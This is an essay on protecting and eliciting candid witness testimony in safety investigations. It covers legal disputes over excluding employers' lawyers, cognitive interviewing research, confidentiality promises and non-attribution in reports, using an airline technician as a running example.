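Oregon's courts had to decide whether employees could have their employer's own representative in the room. After an accident at a Nygaard Logging Company site in August 1996, the company hired a contractor, Gerald Ripka, to represent it. Inspectors from the state safety agency asked to interview several loggers without him, and the loggers refused. Months later the inspectors subpoenaed the loggers to give depositions, which are formal interviews under oath, and the company went to court.

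The trial judge sided with the company. Haselton (2000) recounts in *Nygaard Logging Co. v. State* that the judge read private questioning as a protection for employees that they could turn down. He relied on the instruction in the inspectors' own manual to ask employees whether they wanted privacy. In the manual, "in private" meant without the employer's representative; the employees' representative could stay unless the employee wanted both to leave.

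Oregon's Court of Appeals reversed his ruling. It held that the manual was only internal guidance and that the statute gave inspectors the power to exclude the employer's representative, even when employees wanted him to stay. Another statute guaranteed employers a representative in "proceedings", but the court read that word to mean only formal hearings.

It is less clear whether the loggers really wanted Ripka there. He testified that he told them the company had asked him to attend and he wanted to, but that it was their "free choice". Haselton noted that the company might or might not have pressured them. The loggers may have asked him to stay because they trusted him or because they were afraid to send him away.

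One good reason not to let the employee decide who sits in is that a nervous logger can tell his boss he had no choice if the law requires a private interview. But the rule also excludes a familiar person whom an employee may sincerely want there, and a logger subpoenaed to a deposition may still say little. The inspectors testified that an employer's presence tended to distort what employees told them. The court did not have to decide whether they were right, and its ruling does not show that the loggers said more without Ripka.

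### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission against the company lawyers

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, had more trouble because it tried to exclude lawyers. Its Office of Investigations looks into suspected wrongdoing and can refer cases to prosecutors, so witnesses have more reason to want a lawyer than in a safety investigation.

The commission's investigators had many complaints. White's 1989 memo, *Draft Sequestration and Exclusion Rule*, describes an employee who approached an investigator after his interview and said he had wanted to answer in more detail but felt uncomfortable in front of the company's lawyer. When the investigator told him he could have asked to meet without the lawyer, he replied, "you have to understand, I work for higher management".

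Another field office sent in more examples, which the NRC filed with White's memo. At Duke Power's Catawba plant, NRC investigators were looking into harassment of welding inspectors. The inspectors said that company lawyers had called them together and warned that "dark forces", meaning the investigators, were coming to compare their testimony and look for contradictions that could lead to criminal charges. The investigators ended up interviewing the inspectors away from the plant, after work, which added several months to the investigation.

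In a case involving the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, investigators subpoenaed an outside engineer. They had heard that contractors like him had found errors in a letter from the company to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The company's outside lawyer came as his personal lawyer, though she also represented the company's senior management. She refused to leave, so the investigators ended the interview. When they questioned him six months later, a lawyer paid by the company still sat in.

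These memos came from investigators who wanted a new rule and had looked for cases to support it. An advisory committee that heard both sides in 1983 was more cautious. Industry representatives told it that company lawyers reassured anxious witnesses and that employees often turned down the lawyers' help. Investigators replied that employees could not safely refuse. The committee called the evidence "minimal" and relied on common sense to conclude that at least some employees would hold back.

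A rule proposed by the NRC in 1988, reproduced in *Documents Comprising Regulatory History* (Evans, 1991), describes three ways that employers got into interviews. They asked for a manager to attend, sent the company's lawyer, or offered employees a free outside lawyer. The NRC saw little wrong with a company lawyer attending a top executive's interview, or with a company paying for an independent lawyer whom the employee had picked. It objected when an ordinary employee's lawyer also worked for the company, or when the company had in effect selected the lawyer.

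The final rule of 1990 kept subpoenaed witnesses apart from one another during interviews. It also let investigators exclude a lawyer who represented "multiple interests" if they had a "reasonable basis" to believe that the lawyer's presence would impair the investigation. Several utilities and an engineering company challenged the rule in the federal appeals court in Washington. The case is named after the reactor operators' society, but the court dropped the society as a petitioner because it had not commented on the draft rule, which left only employers to argue for their employees' right to choose a lawyer.

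Ruth Bader Ginsburg, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote the opinion. The court upheld the separation of witnesses after the NRC confirmed that it applied only during the interview. Witnesses could talk to anyone before and after it, and a lawyer who had accompanied one witness could return with the next.

The court struck down the exclusion of lawyers. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal agencies, gives anyone compelled to appear before an agency the right to a lawyer. In a 1976 case about the Securities and Exchange Commission, the same court had held that an agency needed "concrete evidence" that a lawyer would obstruct its investigation before it could exclude him. The NRC admitted that its standard was lower, but argued that an undetected hazard at a reactor was far worse than the financial losses that might follow from a failed securities investigation.

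Ginsburg answered that Congress had written one rule for all agencies and had not asked judges to adjust it to the danger involved. She also noted that the NRC expected to have concrete evidence in nearly every case where it excluded someone, which suggested that it had little need for the lower standard.

The NRC then adopted the court's test in a rule that took effect in March 1993 (NRC, 1992). The current text, eCFR's *Sequestration of witnesses and exclusion of counsel in interviews conducted under subpoena*, requires an investigator to consult the agency's general counsel before excluding a lawyer and to give written reasons within five working days. The witness then has five days to appeal, and an appeal suspends the subpoena until the commission decides. She can also proceed with the interview without a lawyer or take a reasonable time to find another.

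The weakness of this rule is that a company lawyer's presence may keep a witness from giving the evidence needed to exclude him. The NRC's 1991 draft gave examples of such evidence, including that a witness would answer more fully if she did not expect the lawyer to report back, or that she feared for her job. The employee in White's memo said something very similar, but only after the interview, when the lawyer had left.

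The rule also covers only witnesses under subpoena. The 1983 committee found that nearly all NRC interviews were voluntary. In a voluntary interview, a witness can insist on bringing the company's lawyer, and an investigator who objects can only try to change the witness's mind or give up the interview. Brian, who ran the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, alleged in her 2008 *Letter in Response to the February 26, 2008 NRC Region I Letter* that company lawyers had sat in on interviews with security officers at the Peach Bottom plant, where guards had been caught sleeping. She said her staff had seen documents and spoken to people involved. The NRC's regional office closed the matter without findings. If the interviews were voluntary, the lawyers would not have broken the exclusion rule even if she was right.

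### The right to a lawyer, and to which lawyer

The strongest objection to excluding the employer's lawyer is that it may leave the witness without one. The technician may not be able to afford her own lawyer, while the airline's is free and knows the maintenance system better than anyone she could hire at short notice. A federal court accepted a similar argument in 1966, when it let a company director keep the company's lawyer at a securities interview because that lawyer might be the most useful to him. If an investigator sends away the technician's only lawyer and then asks about something that could put her in prison, the investigator can't expect her to answer candidly.

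A right to a lawyer is supposed to protect the witness, but a lawyer who also represents her employer protects her only while her interests match the employer's. She may not know when they no longer do. The 1983 committee suggested borrowing a procedure from the tax authorities, who ask a witness whether she wants the lawyer there, who hired him, who is paying him, and whether she understands that he represents others. The choice remains hers, and she is better informed when she makes it. The procedure would work even better if the lawyer waited outside while she answered.

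She may also not know that she can bring her own lawyer. The committee advised telling only witnesses whom investigators were already pursuing for a crime, because a notice to everyone might frighten people who had nothing to fear. One member, Ralph Spritzer, wanted to warn anyone whose answers were reasonably likely to be incriminating, arguing that sophisticated witnesses already knew their rights. He had the better argument, at least for someone in the technician's position. The commissioners later split three to two over interview policy, and Chilk's *Staff Requirements* records that they added an instruction not to tell interviewees that they couldn't have a private lawyer.

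Other American agencies have different rules on witnesses' lawyers. The Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial chemical accidents, gives voluntary witnesses no right to a lawyer, although its lead investigator may admit one in a limited role, according to the eCFR text. That is compatible with the 1991 ruling, which concerned people an agency had compelled to appear. The federal commodities regulator still has a "reasonable basis" test for excluding a lawyer who represents several witnesses, according to the text on CustomsMobile. Ginsburg's reasoning would make that test hard to defend if someone challenged it in the same court.

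The most practical solution is for the company to pay for a separate lawyer for the witness, but not control that lawyer. Florida Power and Alabama Power eventually hired separate lawyers for their non-management employees, which settled their disputes with the NRC over who could attend, though it took about two years in Alabama. American rules of professional conduct allow someone else to pay a lawyer if the client agrees, the payer does not interfere and the lawyer keeps the client's confidences. A lawyer who hopes for more work from the airline may still be tempted to please it, so the technician should be able to choose the lawyer herself. She then has legal help without her employer listening in, which removes most of the case for letting the company's lawyer stay.

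Interviewing a witness alone does not stop the company from asking her afterwards what she said. In another case in White's memo, company lawyers questioned employees as soon as they left their interviews, and investigators began to disguise their questions so that the answers would reveal less. The Tennessee Valley Authority's lawyers wrote to employees whom the NRC had already interviewed alone, suggesting that they request their transcripts and share them with the company. The letter said nobody was under any pressure to do so and included a sample request form.

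## How the interview is conducted, and experiments on recall

An investigator who has kept the airline's lawyer out of the room still has to get a useful account from the technician. Even a witness with nothing to hide forgets things, picks up details from colleagues and answers differently depending on how the investigator words the questions.

After American Airlines Flight 587 crashed in New York in November 2001, investigators had 354 eyewitness reports. *Cognitive Interviewing* (Godley and Walker, 2023), a training presentation by two ATSB staff, uses those reports to show how much witnesses can differ. Of the witnesses, 56% reported seeing fire and 22% said there was none, while 19% saw the aircraft bank or turn left and 8% saw it go right. They may have been watching at different moments, but hardly any had a reason to lie.

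### Before the first question

People forget fastest soon after an event, so they remember less with each day an interview is delayed. But the technician has worked all night and has just heard that passengers were hurt. The US Forest Service asks its investigators to consider whether a witness is stressed or traumatised, and warns that someone on medication may need a doctor's approval before an interview.

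One compromise is to take a short statement at once and hold the full interview after she has slept. NASA (2006), the US space agency, set out such an arrangement in its rules for investigating mishaps. Its safety staff collect a first account from everyone involved, and anything a witness writes in the first 24 hours is automatically privileged. (NASA has revised these rules since. NASA's *Mishap Program Highlights 2024 Milestones and Improvements* (2025) describes a still newer version as nearly complete.)

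Written statements tend to lack detail. *Accident Investigation Techniques*, a guide to good practice, recommends oral accounts because most people dislike writing and will summarise. A better form can recover some of the missing detail. In *The Self-Administered Witness Interview Tool*, MacLean, Gabbert and Hope (2019) gave mock witnesses to a workplace incident either a traditional report form or a structured one that guided their recall. The structured form produced more correct details, and more precise ones.

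The Forest Service recommends interviewing witnesses in a quiet, private and comfortable place, with frequent breaks and, where possible, no more than two interviewers. SHRM points out that a witness can show where everyone stood if she is at the scene, but may feel safer somewhere else. The Forest Service suggests interviewing her first and taking her to the site afterwards if she needs to clarify something. For the technician, a hotel meeting room would be better than an office in the hangar, where the rest of the shift could see how long she stayed.

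NASA also limits attendance at privileged interviews to the witness, federal employees, and any contractor it has hired to help who has signed a nondisclosure agreement. This keeps out the managers of a witness who works for a contractor, but it doesn't exclude the managers of NASA's own staff, who are federal employees too. For the least serious events, NASA even lets a trained supervisor investigate his own organisation, as long as the safety office appoints someone to make sure the inquiry doesn't punish anyone.

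### One witness at a time

Investigators separate witnesses partly to stop them from agreeing on a story. Experiments on memory give another reason to separate them, even when they don't intend to agree on one.

Gabbert, Memon and Allan (2003), in *Memory Conformity*, showed pairs of people a film of a young woman in an empty office. The partners believed they had watched the same film, but each had seen the event from a different angle, so that, for example, only one could see her take money from a wallet. Some pairs then discussed what they had seen, and everyone recalled the event alone. Of those who had talked, 71% reported at least one detail that only their partner could have seen. Among people who had not seen the theft, about 60% of those who had talked with their partner said that she was guilty, compared with none of those who had not.

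The borrowed details were mostly true, since the woman did take the money, but borrowing reduces the number of independent witnesses. An investigator who hears about the theft from two people thinks he has corroboration, when only one of them saw it. If two people on the technician's shift say that the supervisor mentioned the gate, the investigator needs to know whether both of them heard him say it.

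Godley and Walker warn that crew debriefings, media reports and investigators' leading questions can alter memories, and that witnesses can't tell the added parts from what they saw. The Forest Service therefore asks that witnesses not attend a group stress debriefing before their interviews. If a manager decides that counselling can't wait, the witness should write a statement first. This is sensible, because the alternative is to delay a distressed person's counselling to protect her evidence.

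By the time investigators arrive, the workers on the shift have almost certainly discussed the accident in the car park and by text message. Investigators can still ask the technician who she has spoken to and how she knows each important point.

### What to promise at the start

NASA interviewers begin by reading the witness a fixed statement. They explain that they want to find causes and prevent similar mishaps, not to place blame or determine liability, and that testimony is voluntary. They promise to make every effort to keep it confidential and privileged "to the greatest extent permitted by law".

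That promise is accurate but hard to use, because a witness doesn't know how far the law extends. The statement also leaves out that, under the same rules, investigators who reasonably suspect that criminal activity caused a mishap must stop and notify NASA's inspector general and its lawyers. A witness who had signed for work she hadn't done would want to know that before she started talking.

Other American organizations differ on whether investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality. SHRM, passing on advice from OSHA, agrees with the Forest Service that witnesses need to know that confidentiality is not assured, but the US Air Force's *AFI91-206(I)* (2004) lets safety boards promise it. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at American nuclear weapons sites, goes further in its *Procedures for Safety Investigations*. It considers that it must be able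 to assure "complete confidentiality" so that future witnesses come forward.

These organisations work under different laws, so each may be telling its witnesses the right thing. NASA changes its practice with the circumstances, and grants no privilege when it expects an outside body to be the only investigator, because it might be unable to withhold the statements from that body.

A blunt warning that confidentiality "cannot be assured" is honest, but it leaves a frightened witness to imagine the worst. It would help her more to hear who will see her words and what could change that. In a country with a balancing test like Britain's, the investigator might say:

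> I'm trying to find out why the engine lost its oil, so that it doesn't happen again. I don't decide who was at fault, and I don't work for your airline or the regulator. My team will know what you tell me. We won't put your name in our report, and we won't give your statement to your employer, the regulator or the police unless the High Court orders us to. The court could do that, but it would first weigh the harm to investigations like this one, and I can't tell you how it would decide. If you tell me about a danger to other aircraft, I'll have to report it, but I'll leave your name out. People who know your hangar might still guess who told us. You can have a friend with you, take a break, or get legal advice before we go on. What would you like to ask me?

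The investigator can keep all of these promises. He hasn't promised the witness anonymity or that nothing will happen to her, because he can't guarantee either. If he can compel answers, he should say so and not call the interview voluntary. An NTSB investigator would have to replace the promise about her statement with a warning that a transcript may appear in the public docket under her name.

NASA requires its interviewers to tell a witness at every interview whether it is privileged. Under its rules, an oral statement, or one written after the first day, is privileged only if someone has explicitly told the witness that it won't be released. If an investigator leaves this out of a second interview, what the witness says there may not be privileged, even if the first interview was.

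### Letting the witness talk

After the opening, the interviewer should say as little as possible. The ATSB conducts all its interviews using a method called the cognitive interview, which the American psychologists Ronald Fisher and Edward Geiselman developed in the 1980s for police officers questioning witnesses.

It rests on two ideas about memory. People remember more when they mentally return to the circumstances of an event, and a memory may be reachable by one route when another has failed. The original method turned these ideas into four instructions to the witness:

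- picture the surroundings again, including how you felt
- report everything, even fragments and things that seem trivial
- go through the events in a different order, such as backwards
- describe what someone else who was there would have seen

Interviewers often leave out the last two, and the fourth can lead witnesses to guess. Fisher and Geiselman later added advice on running the conversation, such as building rapport and letting the witness do most of the talking. *Interviewing to elicit best evidence*, a training presentation on a British government website, puts rapport first, then the ground rules and the handover of control, then the free account, and finally questions.

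The interviewer might ask the technician to spend a few seconds picturing the hangar that night before she says anything. He then asks her to tell him, at her own pace, everything she remembers from the moment she picked up the work card. He doesn't interrupt, and when she stops, he waits. Pauses help because they give a witness time to form an image and search her memory more thoroughly, according to a 1997 article by Memon and colleagues quoted in the British presentation.

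The interviewer bases his first questions on the technician's account. If she has said that the aircraft was late, he can repeat that and ask for more detail. Godley and Walker recommend dividing the story into periods and going through each one several times before moving on, with a different focus each time. The technician might first describe what she was doing, then who spoke to whom, then what she was thinking, and finally draw where everyone stood. Jumping between topics makes remembering harder, because people recall details best while they are thinking about that part of the event.

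The investigator fills gaps at the end with closed questions, such as what time the witness signed the card. Leading questions are a last resort. "Did your supervisor tell you to sign?" suggests an answer and shows the witness what the investigator suspects. The investigator can avoid both problems by asking, "Who was nearby while you were finishing the card?"

Changing one word in a question can change the answer. In a 1974 experiment, Loftus and Palmer showed students films of car crashes and asked how fast the cars had been going. Students asked about cars that "smashed" into each other gave estimates that averaged about nine miles an hour higher than those asked about cars that "contacted" each other. An investigator who asks the technician about "the check you skipped" may distort her answer in a similar way, and will probably make her defensive.

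Godley and Walker say that a second or third recall "always gets additional information". That is a trainers' claim, and the additional information isn't always correct. They also caution that remembering changes a memory, and that details recalled long after an event are often wrong even though recalling them makes the witness more confident. It is therefore useful to record whether a detail came up in the first free account or only in the third recall.

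The interviewer also asks about background that a free account may leave out, including how much she had slept, how alert she was and how the task is normally done. Those answers often explain more than her account of the night. If she had worked six nights in a row, for example, the investigators need to look at the roster as well as the seal.

### What the method adds to recall

*The Cognitive Interview* (Memon, Meissner and Fraser, 2010) reviews 25 years of laboratory research on the method. It identifies 65 experiments in 57 published articles and statistically combines the results from 46 articles in a meta-analysis. In most such experiments, researchers show people a film or a staged event, interview some of them with the cognitive method and others with an ordinary or structured interview, and compare their answers with what happened.

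The cognitive interview produced many more correct details than the comparison interview (an effect size of 1.20) and slightly more errors (0.24). An effect size is the gap between the two groups' averages in standard deviations, which measure how much people within a group differ. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in a cognitive interview reports more correct details than about 88% of people in the comparison interview, and more errors than about 59%. If the interviews did not differ, both percentages would be 50%.

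An error here is a real detail remembered wrongly, such as a blue van remembered as green. The review found no difference in confabulations, which are details with no basis in the event. Older adults benefited more than younger ones. Including recent studies of modified versions did not change the effects.

Cognitive interviews produce more errors than standard ones, but they add far more correct details than errors, so the account is not necessarily less reliable overall. An earlier meta-analysis by Köhnken and colleagues in 1999 found that about 85% of the details from cognitive interviews were correct, compared with 82% from standard ones. An investigator still has to check any particular detail before using it.

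Part of the gain may come from what people are willing to mention. Horry et al. (2020), who studied a written form based on the cognitive interview, note that it also tends to increase both correct and incorrect details. They suggest that people lower their threshold for reporting and mention things they would otherwise have left out because they weren't sure. For a safety investigator, the extra correct details are usually worth the extra errors. He can test a half-remembered oil smell against the wreckage, and if the lead is wrong he loses some time.

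These experiments have a serious limitation for accident investigation, because they test memory in people who have little reason to conceal anything. Participants lose nothing by describing a film accurately, and their colleagues won't suffer for it. The technician remembers that she didn't run the engine, and a better retrieval technique won't make it safer for her to say so. Rapport and an uninterrupted account may make an admission easier, but the meta-analysis cannot show that they do. Other experiments have tested whether what people admit depends on who is listening.

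The method should still help with much of what investigators need from her. She may have no wish to hide where she put the torch, whether the new seal felt different, or what time the lights went out in the next bay, but she may not remember these details until someone gives her time. The laboratory results apply fairly directly to details of this kind.

### What the investigator already believes

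An interview relies on the investigator's memory as well as the witness's. Godley and Walker trace the steps by which information passes from an event to the written record, and half of them take place in the investigator's head. He has to understand what the witness says, remember it and retrieve it when he writes it down, and his expectations can distort each step.

MacLean, Brimacombe and Lindsay (2013), in *Investigating Industrial Investigation*, tested whether prior information biases people who investigate workplace incidents. They gave students and professional investigators a simulated industrial incident to investigate, along with the safety history of either a worker or a piece of equipment. That history biased the participants' judgments. Participants also tended to blame the person, which psychologists call correspondence bias, the tendency to explain people's actions by their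 character and overlook their circumstances.

The professionals made more sophisticated decisions than the students. Teaching participants about tunnel vision, the habit of looking only for evidence that fits an early theory, reduced the bias. This result is encouraging, but it came from an exercise, and an investigator months into a real case may find a theory harder to give up.

If the airline hands over the technician's personnel file on the first day and it contains an old warning about paperwork, the investigator may spend the interview on her habits and never ask about the schedule. He can avoid this by reading the file after he has heard her account. He doesn't need it to ask what happened, though he may need it later because her training and experience matter.

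The same kind of information also affects witnesses. In their 2019 experiment with the two report forms, MacLean and colleagues told some participants about a worker's safety history, which influenced what they reported, and the better form did not prevent this. So a manager who tells workers on the shift that "she's been in trouble before" can bias their accounts without speaking to an investigator.

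Interviewers also reveal information to witnesses. The Forest Service advises them not to disclose what the investigation has found, and to show diagrams, maps and photographs only at the end. Withholding evidence has a drawback, because a witness who saw a photograph of the failed seal might recognise something important. Showing it after she has finished her own account lets the investigator get both her unprompted memory and her reaction to the picture.

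### Before the witness leaves

Near the end, the interviewer should ask what he has missed. The last of the Forest Service's sample questions is whether the witness would like to add anything, but a tired witness can easily say no. "What should I have asked you that I didn't?" is harder to dismiss because it implies that the interviewer missed something.

This question matters most for routine shortcuts, which an outsider may not know to ask about. NASA requires its interviewers to find out what a witness thinks may have caused the mishap, as well as what she saw or did. SHRM suggests asking how to prevent similar accidents. A witness who won't say that everyone takes a shortcut may be willing to say that the schedule leaves no time for an engine run.

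The interviewer then goes over the record with the witness. This catches mistakes and can also prompt her memory, since witnesses often add to what they have said when an interviewer summarises it. The Forest Service and SHRM have the witness and the interviewer sign the statement once she has confirmed it. A recording, made with her consent, protects against the investigator's faulty memory, but it also preserves every word, and a court might later order its release.

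Investigators disagree about whether a witness should take home a copy of her interview. Godley and Walker list a copy of the recording among the things to give her at the end. NASA forbids giving a witness a copy of a privileged statement or transcript because it could then no longer ensure confidentiality. The ATSB's practice treats her statement as her own and lets her check it later, while NASA's protects her from a request by her employer for a copy, which she may find hard to refuse. When the Tennessee Valley Authority's lawyers sent employees a form for requesting their transcripts, a witness who couldn't obtain one could simply have said so.

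Finally, the interviewer explains what happens next, takes her contact details and tells her that he may need to speak to her again. She should also know how to reach him, ideally on a number that doesn't go through the airline, because she may remember the oil smell on her way home, or decide two days later that she trusts him enough to mention the supervisor.

### From testimony to report

The investigator now has an account that he has promised not to attribute. NASA requires facts to support every finding in its mishap reports, but it bars the reports from including witness statements or the names of anyone involved, so outside readers can't check the findings against the interviews. NASA partly addresses this by assigning a safety official to each larger investigation. The official must either sign the report to confirm, among other things, that the investigators gathered enough facts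 to support the findings, or describe the report's deficiencies in writing.

Writers can protect a source by replacing the name with the broadest role that keeps the meaning. "A technician on the night shift" could be any of six people, "a technician approved to run engines" might be one of three, and "the technician who replaced the seal" is only one. Privacy researchers call this k-anonymity, where k is the number of people who fit the description. A pronoun can shrink that number too, since "she said" identifies the source if only one woman works on the shift.

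Fixed labels such as "Technician B" can expose a witness's identity. If Technician B describes fitting the seal on one page, everyone at the hangar knows who B is and can attribute every later remark by B to that person. Dropping the label between passages prevents this. But readers then can't tell whether two criticisms came from the same person, so the writer must not make one unhappy employee look like several.

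Investigators can also merge accounts. If four technicians independently describe signing without a check, investigators can write that "several staff on the shift" described the practice, without singling out any of the four. This is honest only if several people did describe it and they hadn't just heard about it from one another. Merging doesn't protect anyone if the report says that all six technicians admitted signing this way, because the airline then knows that each of them did.

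Confirming a claim from records is better still, because the finding then no longer depends on the speaker's word. The technician says the shift often signs for the leak check without running the engine. Engine data can show whether an engine ran, and the work cards show when someone signed. Investigators could compare the two for several hundred late-running aircraft and report how many signatures had no engine run before them. A sceptical manager would find that comparison much harder to dismiss than one employee's story.

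| What the technician said | Record that might confirm it | What still rests on her word |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ran the engine that night | Engine data | Whether she believed it was dry |
| The shift often signs without the check | Engine data compared with months of work cards | Why people do it |
| Gate staff were pressing for the aircraft | Telephone log | Whether the supervisor passed the pressure on |
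| The supervisor said that this type never leaks | Probably none | The remark itself |

Investigators need to search widely enough to hide which witness prompted the search. If they ask the airline only for the cards from her shift during the previous month, they point to her as the source. Asking for a year of cards from every shift and base hides the source and also shows whether the problem is local.

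Checking records doesn't protect everybody. The cards are signed and the airline has both sets of data, so after reading the report it could repeat the comparison and discipline every technician who signed a card with no matching engine run. Investigators can publish totals and leave out card numbers, but they can't stop an employer from consulting its own files. Non-attribution protects the technician as a source, but whether she and her colleagues are disciplined for signing depends on how the airline treats the practice once it is known.

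### When only one person held the role

Non-attribution fails when the description of a witness fits only one person. The hangar has only one night supervisor, so if investigators write in the accident report that "the night supervisor felt under pressure from the gate", people who know the airline can identify him without his name. He may also have more to lose than the technician, because he has to explain both his own conduct and his superiors'.

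The content of a claim can identify its source even when the report doesn't give the witness's role. Suppose only the technician heard the supervisor, who writes her appraisals, say that this type never leaks. If the report said that a supervisor made the remark, without mentioning any witness, most readers wouldn't know who had repeated it, but the supervisor would.

Investigators have several ways to protect the witness, each with a drawback. They can look for a second source, such as another technician who heard the remark, or raise the subject with the supervisor and see whether he volunteers it. He may well guess why they are asking, so the question should be part of a general conversation about delays. They can also report a related fact that a record confirms, such as two calls from the gate shortly before someone signed the card. This protects the witness better, but it shows only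 that gate staff applied pressure, not that the supervisor passed it on.

They can also describe the organisation instead of the person. A finding that the airline had no way to protect safety checks from departure pressure may lead to the same recommendation as a finding about one remark. But if the supervisor's behaviour was the real problem, the general finding lets the airline change a procedure and leave him in charge.

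If the exact claim is essential and nothing else supports it, the investigator should show the witness the passage before publication and ask whether she accepts it. She may suggest wording that protects her better, since she knows what her colleagues already know. If she refuses and the danger is not urgent, leaving the detail out may be the right decision. If a witness is the only person in a role, the investigator should be honest with him at the start of the interview that his name won't appear but people will probably recognise him.

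## Experiments on who is listening and what people admit

The memory experiments behind the cognitive interview mostly used people with nothing to hide, but survey researchers have long studied people who know the answer and would rather not give it. They vary what they promise respondents, or who will read or overhear the answers, and compare what people say. Few have an independent record of what respondents did, so most can count admissions but can't tell how many were true.

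### Students who had cheated

In *The impact of anonymity on responses to sensitive questions*, Ong and Weiss (2000) gave 155 undergraduates a questionnaire and promised them either anonymity or confidentiality. They had separate information about whether 79 of them had cheated. Of the students who had cheated, 25% admitted it under confidentiality and 74% under anonymity.

The groups were small. Even if all 79 students had cheated and been split evenly between the two conditions, each percentage would have a margin of error of about 14 points. The gap is far too wide to be due to chance, but the true rate under confidentiality could easily be 15% or 35%.

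Since an interview cannot be anonymous, the lower figure is closer to an investigator's situation. It is discouraging, because three in four of the students who had cheated denied it or kept quiet even after a promise of confidentiality. But the experiment compared only the two promises and had no group that received neither, so it cannot show how much a promise of confidentiality increases admissions compared with no promise.

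Ong and Weiss also told some students that a behaviour was common and others that it was rare, which made no difference to what they admitted. An investigator who told the technician that plenty of people sign for checks they haven't seen would be suggesting an answer to her, and on this evidence might not make her more forthcoming.

### Three witnesses instead of one

An investigator can usually ask more than one person. Suppose three people on the technician's shift know that staff sign for the leak check without running the engine. If each independently discloses this with probability *p*, the chance that all three keep quiet is (1 − *p*)³, so the chance that at least one speaks is 1 − (1 − *p*)³. For *n* witnesses, the chance that at least one speaks is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

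If three witnesses answer independently, each with the students' 25% admission rate under confidentiality, the chance that at least one admits something is 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%. At the students' 74% rate under anonymity, it is 1 − 0.26³, or about 98%.

| Chance that each witness discloses | At least one of three discloses | At least two of three disclose |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 58% | 16% |
| 74% | 98% | 83% |

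Asking several people partly makes up for their reluctance, but it would take fourteen witnesses at 25% to give the investigator the same 98% chance that three at 74% give him. The last column probably matters more to him, because he needs a second account to corroborate the first and to avoid exposing the only person who talked, and reluctant witnesses will seldom give him two accounts.

The formula assumes that each witness decides whether to stay silent independently of the others, which is unlikely on a night shift. The three witnesses have the same supervisor and may have heard the same rumour about who will lose a licence. At the Catawba nuclear plant, company lawyers called the welding inspectors together to warn them about investigators, which frightened them all at once.

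Suppose that half of all hangars have had a meeting like that, and each witness there has a 5% chance of disclosing, while each witness in the other half has a 45% chance. A witness picked at random still has a 25% chance. But the chance that at least one of three witnesses discloses is 14% in the hangars that had the meeting and 83% in the others. The average is 49%, compared with 58% if each witness independently had a 25% chance. If everyone on a shift either talks or stays silent together, the chance falls to 25% and the extra interviews add nothing.

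Fear that the whole shift shares therefore hinders an investigator more than the same amount of fear scattered at random. Interviewing a fourth witness from that shift helps him less than removing whatever frightened them all, or interviewing someone who has since left the airline. Candour can spread too, since a witness who believes the secret is already out has less reason to keep it. That helps with corroboration, but somebody still has to speak first, and the investigator can't tell the others that she did without breaking his promise to her.

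### When the employer reads the answers

The students were answering researchers. Studies of soldiers and police officers are closer to the technician's situation, because the people asking the questions could affect the respondents' careers.

American soldiers returning from Iraq or Afghanistan must fill in an official health form that asks about depression, post-traumatic stress and other problems. Psychiatric News' *Soldiers Refrain From Revealing MH Problems* reports on a study by Warner and colleagues (2011), who gave soldiers from one infantry brigade the same screening questions on an anonymous survey at about the same time. Of the 2,500 invited, 1,712 took part. Rates of depression, post-traumatic stress, suicidal thoughts and interest in getting help were two to four times as high on the anonymous survey as on the army's form. About a fifth of those who screened positive for depression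 or post-traumatic stress said they were uncomfortable answering the official form honestly.

One form carried the soldier's name and went to the army, while the other was anonymous and went to researchers. Either difference could have produced the gap.

*Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?* (Fear, Seddon and colleagues, 2012) describes a British survey that gave questionnaires to 611 military personnel in Iraq. Every other form was anonymous, and the rest were otherwise identical but asked for a name, service number and home address. The researchers told everyone that commanders would not see individual answers.

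Probable post-traumatic stress disorder appeared on fifteen of the anonymous forms (4.8%) and five of the named ones (1.7%), so the large difference in rates comes from a small number of people. Common mental disorders affected far more people, at rates of 22.9% and 18.1%, and that difference could be due to chance. People were more likely to say on the anonymous form that asking for help would make them look weak. About four in ten agreed on either form that it would affect their career.

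When both forms went to researchers, adding a name to one changed some answers but hardly affected others. This fits the idea that people worry mainly about who will read their answers, though the post-traumatic stress figures count somewhat against it. The two armies also differ in too many other ways for a firm comparison.

*Mental health screening amongst police officers* (Marshall, Milligan-Saville and colleagues, 2021) examined the employer's influence more directly. Ninety officers in an Australian police force answered the same questions about their mental health twice. The force ran the first survey, and officers knew that its psychologists might follow up on their answers. University researchers ran the second within six weeks and promised not to give the employer any identifiable information.

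On the force's survey, officers reported 76.3% of the symptoms they later disclosed to the researchers. Constables and senior constables reported 64.9%, compared with 81.6% for inspectors and superintendents. Officers with the most severe symptoms reported 70.3%, compared with 84.1% for those with the mildest. If the same pattern holds after an accident, junior staff and the people with the most to report will withhold more from their employer than others do.

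The paper calls the second survey anonymous, but the researchers used staff numbers to link each officer's two sets of answers, so in this report's terms it was confidential. That makes the study more useful for accident investigation, because an outside investigator can also offer confidentiality.

The paper describes weaknesses in its design. Every officer answered the employer's survey first, which may have made them more aware of their symptoms by the second survey. Some officers' symptoms may also have worsened between the two. The groups by rank were small, with 23 people in the lowest-ranked group, and their ranges of uncertainty overlap. The 90 officers were also a minority of the 694 invited, and those who distrusted the exercise probably stayed away, so the real gap may be larger. A better experiment would have sent half of the officers the researchers' survey first.

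### Promises that reassure and promises that alarm

Singer, Von Thurn and Miller (1995), in *Confidentiality assurances and response*, combined the results of experiments that varied the strength of the confidentiality promise. They found no general improvement in survey response from stronger assurances. When the questions were about sensitive matters, stronger assurances produced a small but statistically significant improvement, which remained after they accounted for other differences between the experiments.

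That is what one would expect if promises of confidentiality matter only to people with something to protect. Someone filling in her date of birth doesn't care much who sees it. In an experiment on 30,000 American households, Dillman, Singer and Clark found no significant difference in census form return rates between two prominent confidentiality assurances. Telling people that the law required a reply did increase returns, even when the message appeared only on the envelope. The experiment did not test whether compulsion also produces fuller answers, which is the harder problem for investigators who can summon a witness.

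A promise can also put people on their guard. In a German study, *Der Einfluß von Datenschutzzusagen auf die Teilnahmebereitschaft an Umfragen*, Hippler, Schwarz and Singer (1990) found that an elaborate data-protection assurance could make people less willing to take part in a survey, apparently because they took it as a sign that awkward questions were coming.

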